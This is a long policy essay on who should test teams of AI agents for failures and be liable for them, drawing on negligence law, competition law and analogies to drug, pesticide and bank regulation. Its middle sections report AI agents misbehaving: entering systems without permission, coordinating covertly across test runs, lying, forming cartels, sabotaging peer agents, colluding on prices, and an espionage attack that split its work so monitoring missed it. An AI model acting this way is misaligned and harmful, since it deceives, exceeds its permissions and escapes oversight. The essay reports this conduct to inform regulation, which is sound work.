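The main reply is that ignorance is a poor defence in negligence, since courts also ask what a reasonable company would have found out. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a group test costs $200,000 and would prevent an ordering loop that otherwise hits one shop in a thousand each year and costs that shop $1 million. For a developer with one shop as a customer, the expected loss is $1,000 a year, so skipping the test is reasonable. With 20,000 shops, the expected loss is $20 million a year, and skipping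 the test looks careless.

Under the EU's Directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but not merely because it didn't look for the defect or know about it. Recent experiments with teams of agents make this defence harder to use, because they show that failures in such teams can be discovered.

This reply is strongest for injuries and damaged homes. For a purely financial loss like the hardware chain's, an American court may decide that the developer owed no duty of care, so it wouldn't matter whether skipping the test was careless.

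Even where a developer has a duty, its incentives are mixed. It faces the least liability if it runs the test and fixes what it finds, and the most if it finds a serious danger and does nothing, because American juries can add punitive damages when a company knowingly disregards a risk. Not testing falls somewhere in between, and may tempt a developer that expects to find a problem it can't afford to fix.

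A court would also consider which tests developer A could have run. It would probably not blame A for failing to test with the wholesaler's real pricing agent, since A had no access to that agent's instructions or data. But it might ask why A never built a simple simulated seller that raised its prices when orders increased.

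## What one company can see, test and change

The tests developer A could have run depend on what it can see and control. A developer has full control of its models' weights and training. It also designs the safeguards around the models it hosts, sets the terms for customers' use of them, and can log that use.

The logs can be enormous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including logs from subagents, which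 are agents that take their tasks from another agent. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these and found no new case as serious.

No outsider could have carried out that search alone. But the fourth incident had gone unnoticed in Anthropic's own records for about seven months, so a company can hold the evidence without knowing it. By the time its models can automate AI research, Anthropic wants to have central logs of all critical development work, with AI checking them for problems. It calls this "eyes on everything".

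A developer sees much less of what its customers build. If developer A hosts the model behind the hardware chain's purchasing agent, the agent's requests and the model's replies pass through A's servers, though some business customers arrange for the developer not to keep them. A can't see the rest of the chain's software or the instructions given to the wholesaler's agent. If customers download the weights and run the model themselves, A can't see the requests or replies either.

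Outside testers can also run a developer's model where the developer isn't watching. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing them. The institute reported this in August 2026. A month later, Anthropic planned to assess the transcripts itself but had not yet done so.

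Reid and colleagues advise companies that use agents to work out where "their unilateral reach ends". Developers have some influence beyond that point because they can set cautious defaults, limit how fast an agent acts, or close a customer's account. Goemans and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, which would help one company's agent recognise another's, but only if other companies adopted the same scheme.

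### Counting the pairs

If four developers have three models each, the twelve models make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. Each developer's three models make three pairs, so 12 pairs are within one company and 54 combine models from different companies. This split depends a good deal on the kind of group counted.

| Kind of group | Within one company | Across companies |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 12 | 0 |
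| Two different models | 12 | 54 |
| Three different models | 4 | 216 |

These figures are counts of combinations and don't measure how often each one occurs or how much harm it could do. A company that builds a product from many agents often runs them all on one model, so teams of copies are common. The 12 combinations in the top row might account for more real activity than the 216 in the bottom row.

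A company can often test its own models with a rival's, since anyone with an account can usually run a released model. Meta ran rivals' models when it compared Muse Spark with Claude and Gemini. Suppose each of the four developers has three models, two released and one kept in-house. Developer A can run its own three and its rivals' six released models, so it can test 36 of the 66 pairs. The only pairs that no developer can test alone are the six that combine unreleased models from two different companies. Those models are also the least likely to interact, at least while their developers keep them contained.

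A company can see only what a rival's model produces. It can't study the weights, test a version without safeguards or retrain the model if something goes wrong, as it can with its own. The EU's Code of Practice reflects this difference in its rules on reference models.

A developer can often prevent a failure between two companies' agents by changing only its own. If developer A finds in a test that its purchasing agent and developer B's pricing agent keep driving up orders and prices, A can stop the loop by limiting its own agent's orders. B's help would make the failure easier to understand, but A can prevent it without that help.

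Customers' systems are a much bigger obstacle than rivals' models. If each of the twelve models had 1,000 customers with their own instructions and tools, there would be 12,000 systems and almost 72 million pairs. All four developers together couldn't test every pair, so they would have to choose a few typical ones, as a car company crash-tests a few cars against a few kinds of barrier.

### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

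In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) called this a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation". OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public programming interface and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models that would have interfered with the tests.

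The Claude models and OpenAI's o3 protected a secret password perfectly. The Claude models generally did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while the two OpenAI models answered more often and made more things up.

The two companies tested the models one at a time. OpenAI ran four groups of tests, on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, made-up facts and scheming, and reported each model's results separately. A joint task for Claude and GPT agents would have needed little extra access, because each company could already run the other's models.

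OpenAI also had trouble making fair comparisons. It knew its own models far better than Anthropic's, and it left out one kind of test because the two companies structure their instructions differently. In another test, people had found the attacks by working on particular models, and OpenAI replayed them on Claude, so it might have missed other weaknesses in Claude. OpenAI thought standard testing software would make later exchanges easier, and that independent bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute could help with this.

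All the models were already on sale, so the exchange couldn't have affected the decisions to release them. By the time OpenAI published its results in August, it had also launched GPT-5. Such exchanges do not seem to have become routine. When Goemans and colleagues recommended in June 2026 that developers cooperate more on testing, they still used this exchange as their example of two developers doing so.

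### Which barriers are real

Terms of service, trade secret law, security rules and competition law might discourage developers from testing their models together. All four contain prohibitions, but most of those prohibitions don't cover joint tests.

Terms of service are contracts, and a developer can close the account of a customer who breaks them. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but a rival can still test Claude. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access because OpenAI's staff were using Claude Code, but that Anthropic had promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. It is less clear what a rival may do with the results. If OpenAI used transcripts of GPT agents working with Claude to train safer GPT agents, it might well be breaking Anthropic's terms.

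American trade secret law protects information only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and EU law has a similar condition. A developer that put its training methods online would lose this protection, but one that showed them to a tester under a confidentiality agreement would normally keep it. The law punishes people who take or leak a secret without permission, but it doesn't stop the owner from sharing it, so a developer that won't share its own secrets is being cautious. If its logs contain customers' secrets or personal data, however, contracts and privacy law can forbid the developer from passing them to a rival.

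Security is a good reason not to hand over weights. Anthropic looks forward to an industry-wide safety regime in which developers would no longer have to treat one another as threats to their weights, which implies that they may have to for now. But a joint test doesn't require sharing weights, because each agent can run on its own developer's servers while the two exchange messages. Governments can also impose prohibitions on security grounds, as the US did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

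Competition law is the hardest of the four to judge. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, with an exception for some that bring wider benefits. Neither bans all cooperation between competitors. American courts condemn price-fixing almost automatically but weigh the benefits and harms of most other collaborations. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh joint research and experiments in this way. If the companies notify the authorities, it also limits damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount.

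A European case shows roughly what competition law lets rivals do together. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It accepted some of their technical cooperation, such as jointly developing some of the exhaust-cleaning software. By the same reasoning, two AI developers could probably run their agents together and publish what happened. They would take a much bigger legal risk by exchanging prices and launch dates, or by agreeing that neither would make its models safer than the law requires.

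An agreement to delay releases until both companies had passed a joint test would also be legally risky, even if both wanted to protect the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's defense of its ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. An AI developer's lawyers could reasonably worry that a court would also reject a safety argument for a joint pause.

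For testing alone, competition law is mostly a reason for caution. That caution is understandable because the US authorities withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, leaving companies with less to rely on. Using an intermediary can reduce the risk. METR already works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and could run a mixed group of agents without telling either company about the other's plans.

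### Teams inside one company

None of these barriers prevents a developer from testing its own models together. If lack of control were the only reason for testing models one at a time, developers would thoroughly test teams of their own agents and leave out only teams that include other companies' agents.

Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, looked at system cards in August 2026 and reported only one multi-agent evaluation, Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic tests of ability in the card for Claude Opus 5. The foundation promotes work on cooperation between AI systems, so Anderson has some interest in finding a gap.

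The count is also a little too low. In Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5, one agent scored 88.0% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and a team scored 93.3%. xAI and Meta had also published some scores for their many-agent products. But these examples mostly support Anderson's broader complaint. The BrowseComp result measures how well a team does its job, not whether it takes risks that one agent would avoid. The same is apparently true of the tests of Opus 5, since Anthropic lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the model's capabilities.

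In Vending-Bench Arena, where agents run competing vending machine businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to training that was meant to make Claude better at business and harder for hostile agents to exploit. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared, according to Anderson. A developer can therefore use a group test to find a problem, identify a likely cause and change its own training.

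Anthropic has run more group tests than its cards suggest, but it published many of them as research. In an August 2026 experiment, it gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes, and disguised their own software as another agent's.

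The researchers ran this test 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. A customer choosing between these models for a shared codebase would want to know about this difference, and testing one agent alone couldn't have revealed it.

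In another experiment, three to eight agents sold the same goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices to the penny without any channel, by reading a public list. Agents also had trouble combining what they knew. When four agents each held some of the facts needed for a decision, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

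Testing agents as a group can also change the hacking results that developers already publish. Anthropic set 45 Mythos Preview agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and gave them a shared forum. They found 266 flaws, while separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21. The gap is partly because the team used about four times as much text and searched more widely. In the code both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. But only 12 flaws were found by both, so the separate agents missed 254 that the team found, and the team missed 9 that the separate agents found.

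### What the cards and reports leave out

Anthropic may be starting to include this kind of test in its cards. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out after Anderson's survey, and Mowshowitz discusses part of its alignment chapter under the heading "The Anti-Swarm". The heading suggests that Anthropic now looks at how the model behaves around a misbehaving group of agents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 considers groups partly through monitoring, with a long appendix on how the company watches internal use, including training and evaluations. It also discusses context-dependent misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims only in certain situations, and warns that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Anderson thinks the report is generally thoughtful but underestimates how many copies of a model could go wrong at once.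 If a misleading file in a shared codebase affects one copy, it may well affect every other copy that reads it.

The evidence on OpenAI and Google DeepMind is thinner. Anderson's survey implies that neither had published a group test of conduct in a system card by August, but it came before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so it doesn't cover the companies' current cards. OpenAI had the opportunity to run such tests. It trains models to work as subagents and believes that this training helped make the agents in the Hugging Face break-in defer to one another. Some of those agents justified continuing the attack by noting that their peers were doing it. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for the evaluations involved.

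Developers can also overlook a group of agents working together, even in logs they already have. When a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for espionage in 2025, it had some agents divide the work into harmless-looking tasks and others carry them out. Anthropic hosted all these agents and had the full record, but its monitoring failed to recognise the combined task. Anderson knows of no current monitoring method that follows more than one agent's actions at a time. If the attackers had divided the work between Claude and GPT, neither company would have controlled all the agents or had the full record.

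Lack of control therefore explains some of the gap between companies but very little of the gap inside them. Anthropic has good reason not to certify how Claude will behave with a rival's unreleased model, which it doesn't control. But lack of control can't explain why a Claude team's score on a search test is in a system card, while the behaviour of three copies of Claude in one codebase is in a research post. Product launches explain this difference better, because a higher search score helps sell the model.

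A more serious rival explanation is that the methods for testing groups are immature. Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps in current methods, and Goemans and colleagues say that governing such systems first requires better tests. Testers can mark a search question against a right answer, but it is harder to mark a team that sabotages its colleagues for an hour and then apologises. Testers also have to choose the number of agents, their instructions and how they communicate. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike than its test agents, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude.

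These problems are a good reason not to make a release depend on a pass mark for teams, but a weaker reason to leave the results out of a system card. Developers already publish tests of single models that rely heavily on judgement, as Anthropic did when it struggled to rule out that Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The tests can also be done fairly quickly. The 120 runs of the rewriting experiment were independent and lasted up to four hours each, so a developer with enough computers could finish them all in an afternoon.

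Most of these experiments date from the second half of 2026, and a new test can take a few releases to reach a system card. If developers left such tests out mainly because the methods were immature, the 2027 cards should start to include tests of how a developer's own agents treat one another, even where no law requires them.

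## Rules that use another unit: companies, drugs, pesticides and banks

A law could make developers test their own agents together by setting duties for the company as a whole instead of model by model. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers largely as companies, and some members of Congress want to treat AI developers similarly. Drug and pesticide regulators took a different approach to combinations after finding that products that looked safe alone could do harm together.

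### Regulating the developer

Entity-based regulation means rules triggered by features of a company, such as its research spending, instead of features of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed it for frontier AI in July 2025. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on general-purpose AI counts, so a bank could spend heavily on software for loan decisions without coming under the rules.

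The $1 billion figure is an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine the spending test with a compute threshold. A spending test would cover some companies that current laws miss, such as the company with a hundred models that each fall below the EU's threshold, provided it spent enough in total. It would also cover the well-funded start-up with no customers, which avoids SB 53's fuller duties because that law counts revenue.

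Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some dangers don't come from any particular model. Testing a model would not reveal them. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret, such as a much cheaper way to train, and use it to build powerful models of its own. A developer that vets new staff badly might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. The developer might also quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to guard against theft and sabotage.

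Other dangers come from several models at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They also imagine a developer that has a highly capable agent with no secret data about making biological weapons and a much weaker model with some. Each might pass its own assessment, yet the agent could get the data from the weaker model.

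A company-level rule would also avoid the question of when a changed model counts as new. The developer would regularly report on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, much as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whether it called that decision a launch, an update or a new kind of training.

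The duties could be light or heavy. A law might only require developers to publish information, or it might make them appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The heaviest rules could regulate AI companies like nuclear power stations, with operating licences and constant inspection. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between these options, and say they might disagree with each other about the details.

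Ball and Ramakrishnan support their choice of unit by comparing drugs with banks. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and once the pills leave the factory, the company can rarely do anything that makes them more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. They think a leading AI developer is more like a bank, because a widely used model needs constant protection against new attacks.

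Ball made the case again in *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional in June 2026, before starting a job at OpenAI. The post adds that a rule written for a fixed model would be very hard to apply if weights changed every day and differed between users. Ball again calls for private auditors to check whether each developer follows its own safety framework and how it uses AI to build better AI.

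*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) likewise recommends that auditors assess risks across the whole organisation, not just in single systems. It also recommends relying much more on information that companies don't publish, as auditors in older industries do.

A bill in Congress contains much of this. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A summary from Trahan's office (2026) describes thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. Large developers would have to publish and follow a company-wide framework and have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. Under the bill text from Trahan's office, licensed private bodies would also judge whether the very largest developers' frameworks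 and internal governance are adequate.

The bill keeps some duties for each model, including model cards. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, apparently including this one, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### What a company rule would miss

Goemans and colleagues expect rules for companies to work poorly for open-weight models and decentralised development, because there may be no company to apply them to. Suppose a covered developer publishes a model's weights in March, and in June a group of volunteers finds a way to make the model much better at hacking. The developer can report the discovery but can't recall the copies, and the rule doesn't cover the volunteers because they spend far less than $1 billion.

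If twenty independent laboratories each spend $60 million on parts of a shared model, they spend $1.2 billion together, but none of them is covered because each is below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would catch a single company that splits itself up to stay below the threshold by using the kind of tests that banking and labour law already have for companies under common control. Those tests wouldn't cover laboratories that really are independent. Ball and Ramakrishnan also admit that "we do not have any very good answer" if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, though they think the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

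Critics also worry that company rules favour incumbents. Whether they do depends heavily on the rule. A high spending threshold protects small companies by exempting them. A licence favours incumbents if a newcomer has to wait a year for one while its established competitors keep selling. Even a simple spending threshold will need updating, because a fixed sum covers more companies as the industry's spending grows. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need changing less often than a compute threshold, which is plausible.

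Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A developer could appoint a risk officer, publish a long framework and pass every audit without ever running two of its models together, if the framework didn't require that test. Ball accepts that auditors would at first only check companies against their own promises. He argues that nobody yet knows how to write a really good safety standard, and that auditors working inside the laboratories would learn how.

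Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, doubts that such auditors would be independent, since the companies they assess would be paying them. Stout compares them to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the sellers of mortgage investments and gave high ratings to many bad ones before the 2008 financial crisis. Stout would rather control who can use the most dangerous capabilities, perhaps with identity checks like those banks use. This is a reasonable approach to misuse, but it wouldn't help with the purchasing loop, because both customers were legitimate businesses.

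A company-level rule would not necessarily prevent that loss either. The two agents ran on different developers' models, so the orders would still have grown to $1 million even if a regulator had found that each developer tested all its own agents as a group. The hardware chain and the wholesaler chose the instructions that caused the loop, and neither spends $1 billion on AI research.

Applying the rule to companies instead of models would also leave out most of the pairs counted earlier, because they combine models from different developers. The rule could still help indirectly by requiring A to test its purchasing agent against a simulated seller. But that would require A to study outside products, and lawmakers could attach the same requirement to a model just as easily.

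The smartphone example from Leicht, who also favours entity-based rules, points to the same limit. Supervising each company would probably have caught more than reviewing each phone, but no single company could have measured or stopped the combined effect on teenagers.

### Drugs: one product, tested with others

Drug companies seek approval for one product at a time, but they have to consider what happens when patients take it with other companies' products. A company tests a new molecule on animals, then usually on healthy people to look for basic toxicity, and then on patients. It sends the results to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can refuse to let it sell the drug. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this approval regulation, in which the government requires tests and can veto the product based on the results.

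Cases in the 1990s showed why testing each drug alone was not enough. Terfenadine, sold in the United States as Seldane, was a popular hay fever drug that was safe for most people. A liver enzyme normally breaks it down quickly, but ketoconazole, a drug for fungal infections, blocks that enzyme. Terfenadine could therefore build up in patients who took both drugs and fatally disrupt their heartbeat. Seldane left the American market in 1998. That year, the maker of Posicor, a blood pressure drug, withdrew it after about a year on sale because it interacted dangerously with many other medicines. The FDA had issued its first guidance on laboratory studies of drug interactions in 1997.

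Regulators have since agreed on a common method. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M12 on drug interaction studies* covers interactions that involve enzymes or transporters, which are proteins that carry drugs into and out of cells. The company first tests in the laboratory which enzymes process its drug and which ones the drug blocks or stimulates. If the results suggest a problem, it gives volunteers the new drug together with a well-understood one that relies on the same enzyme, and measures how much of each reaches the blood. It then uses the results to advise doctors, for example to lower the dose or never to combine the two drugs. The guideline mainly covers small chemical molecules and only briefly covers biological drugs such as antibodies.

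The FDA adopted the guideline in August 2024 as *M12 Drug Interaction Studies* (2024). According to slides from the FDA, nine regulators and six industry organisations helped prepare it. Such guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that ignored it would have to convince the FDA in some other way that its drug was safe. *ICH M12 Drug Interaction Final Guidance* (Reynolds, 2024) presents the studies as part of a drug's normal development programme, so the results are available when the FDA decides on approval.

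Standard test drugs make this testing practical. A thousand medicines make 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, far too many to test. If each company tests its medicine with ten standard drugs that represent the main enzymes, the total falls to 10,000 studies, and laboratory results can make many of those unnecessary. The standard drugs are already on sale, so no company needs a competitor's permission or trade secrets.

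Drug interactions weaken the contrast between drugs and banks. A company can make another company's drug more dangerous by launching a medicine that interacts with it, even though, as Ball and Ramakrishnan say, a drug's own maker can rarely make it more dangerous after shipping it. Regulators responded by widening what a company has to find out about its product before selling it, while keeping the single product as the unit of approval.

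The same could work for AI up to a point. A public body could maintain a set of standard simulated agents, such as a seller that raises its prices when orders increase, and developers could report how their models behave with each. Developer A would not need access to the wholesaler's real agent.

Such a set would be much less reliable than the standard drugs. A few enzymes account for most of the important drug interactions, and they work broadly the same way in every patient. Nobody has found a similarly short list of ways AI agents affect one another. A drug's molecule also stays the same, so the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. But a customer can change an agent's instructions or tools in an afternoon. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes make it difficult to say what the regulated product is, or to combine evidence from different versions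 of it.

They also note that a failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, whereas a developer can use an unreleased AI model internally, or someone can steal it. Approval before sale therefore protects the public less well from AI than from drugs. Companies also may not do the further studies they promise to carry out after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years after approval, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments.

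### Pesticides: chemicals assessed as a group

American pesticide law makes the government responsible for studying combinations of pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets "tolerances", the legal limits on how much of each pesticide can remain in food. EPA's *Guidance on Cumulative Risk Assessment of Pesticide Chemicals* explains that assessments had historically covered individual chemicals and single routes of exposure, such as food or water. But people encounter several pesticides by several routes at once.

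In 1993 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported that the existing approach to pesticides did not protect infants and children well enough, and recommended counting their combined exposure to pesticides with the same toxic effect. Three years later Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which requires the EPA to consider the cumulative effects of chemicals that share a "common mechanism of toxicity". Chemicals share one if they cause the same harm through essentially the same sequence of biochemical events, according to the EPA's *Common Mechanism Groups; Cumulative Exposure and Risk Assessment*.

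The EPA has to convert doses of the chemicals in a group to a common scale before it can add them up. Suppose a child takes in 4 micrograms of pesticide X each day, and the safe limit for X is 10. The child also takes in 2 micrograms of Y, which is twice as toxic as X, and 8 micrograms of Z, which is half as toxic as X. Each dose is equivalent to 4 micrograms of X, so all three pesticides pass when assessed alone. Together the doses are equivalent to 12 micrograms of X, which is over the limit.

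The makers of X, Y and Z could each have tested their own product perfectly and still missed this. None of them controls how much of the other two pesticides farmers use, or knows what the child eats. The EPA receives safety data from every manufacturer and can combine it with measurements of residues in food and water. It can then lower a pesticide's tolerance or end one of its uses. The EPA's *Assessing Cumulative Risk* describes the question as whether the pesticides, as a group, meet the legal standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm".

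The agency took more than five years to put the new duty into practice. It finished its guidance in January 2002 and that June published its *Revised OP Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2002), which covered the organophosphates, a large family of pesticides that affect the nervous system. The EPA has now assessed five groups. It also examined two other families, the thiocarbamates and dithiocarbamates, and concluded that they did not share a common mechanism.

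The closest AI equivalent is the 20,000 purchasing agents built on developer A's model, which might all order early when prices rise. A regulator could treat this behavior as the common mechanism and ask whether a market can absorb all those orders at once, including any from similar agents built on other developers' models. This approach would be less useful for the loop between the purchasing agent and the pricing agent, because the two agents do different things and cumulative assessment under the Act mainly addresses how similar chemicals add to one another's effects.

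The effects of agents don't add up as neatly as those of doses, either. Ten thousand purchasing agents might have no visible effect on a market, and another thousand might start a price spiral. The EPA can also measure the pesticide left on an apple, but no agency tracks how many agents are buying hardware or what instructions they have.

### Banks: from each firm to the whole system

Banks are the main precedent for supervising companies instead of products, and also the clearest example of how supervising companies one at a time can fail. Examiners traditionally checked whether a particular bank could pay its debts. Suppose ten banks each hold $100 billion of investments, funded by $95 billion of debt and $5 billion of their owners' money, and each must keep the owners' share at 5% or more. If each bank's investments lose $1 billion in value, the owners' share falls to $4 billion out of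 $99 billion, which is below 5%. A bank can return to 5% by selling $19 billion of investments and using the money to repay debt, which leaves it with $80 billion of investments and $4 billion of its owners' money.

This is prudent for one bank. If all ten banks do it at once, they offer $190 billion of investments for sale, the price falls further, and every bank is short again. This closely resembles the loop between the purchasing and pricing agents, because each participant follows a sensible rule and its response makes the others' position worse.

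Something like this happened on a much larger scale in 2008. Banks that had invested in mortgages were also relying on one another, and many had paid the same insurance company, AIG, to cover their losses. AIG had promised more than it could pay if the whole mortgage market fell, but an examiner looking at one bank might reasonably have thought that the insurance made the bank safer. That September, the US government had to rescue AIG with a loan of $85 billion.

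Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 112 requires a new body, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, to identify risks to the stability of the whole American financial system. The council brings together the heads of the main financial regulators. A new research office collects data for it and can demand information from companies. The Federal Reserve must also run yearly stress tests, in which it calculates how large banks would cope with the same imagined recession. Regulators still supervise each bank separately.

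The wider body doesn't always have much power of its own. The European Systemic Risk Board, set up around the same time, can issue warnings and recommendations but can't give orders to a bank. The American council can place a large company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, and it did this to four companies, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. MetLife sued, and a federal court overturned the decision in 2016. By the end of 2018 the council had released the other three.

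Looking at more companies also doesn't help if regulators test for the wrong danger. Carpenter and Ezell note that stress tests existed before 2008 but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A test of fifty AI agents could miss a serious failure for the same reason.

Bank regulators started with advantages that AI regulators don't have. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, compared with the 36 people in the EU's model evaluation unit, and that regulators see hundreds or thousands of figures from each bank every quarter. Loans between banks are contracts for definite sums, so a regulator with the right records can work out how much each bank owes the others. Two AI agents, by contrast, may interact for only a few seconds and leave records that only the agents' owners can see.

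A bank's capital is useful because it absorbs losses whatever their cause. AI regulators have no general equivalent, but a spending limit on an AI purchasing agent works similarly, because it caps the damage if the agent gets stuck in a loop nobody foresaw.

### Who would have the duty for AI agents

| Industry | Who must examine combinations? | What prompted this? | Who can act on the results? |
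|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The company seeking approval | Dangerous interactions between approved drugs | The company and the FDA |
| Pesticides | The EPA | Evidence about children's combined exposure | The EPA |
| Banks | Public bodies, alongside each bank's supervisor | The 2008 financial crisis | Mainly the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators |
| General-purpose AI under the EU Code | The developer, which need not test a group | Experts' concerns about future risks | The developer and the AI Office |

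Drug companies could take on the duty of studying drug interactions because one company can test its drug with others already on the market, then change its own dose or warning. An AI developer could do much of the testing that developers now leave out in the same way, including tests of teams of its own agents. Regulators could ask for these results with each new model without first creating a new unit of regulation.

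For pesticides and banks, the missing information was spread across many companies, and none of them could have corrected the problem alone. Lawmakers gave the duty to public bodies that could collect data from all the companies, and relied on regulators that already had power over them. An AI regulator such as the EU's AI Office is in a weaker position, because it can demand documents from developers A and B but doesn't supervise how hardware shops and wholesalers buy and sell. Some other body would have to supervise that market, such as a trade regulator or, if the agents meet on one trading platform, the platform's operator.

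All three industries also waited for evidence of harm or serious exposure before they widened their assessments. This partly supports the accountability explanation, since the dangers of combinations existed while regulators were still assessing drugs, pesticides and banks one at a time. Ignorance may also explain the delay, because scientists had to work out how a liver enzyme could make two safe drugs dangerous together. AI developers can plead ignorance less easily, since their own researchers have already published experiments in which groups of agents fail.

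Company-level rules could still be a useful step towards supervising groups of agents from different developers. If every large developer had to report regularly on how its agents behave with others, one regulator could compare the reports and notice that one developer's agents order early when prices rise, while another's raise prices when orders increase. But someone would have to be responsible for comparing them. Before 2008, American regulators had detailed reports from individual banks, but no agency was responsible for the stability of the system as a whole.
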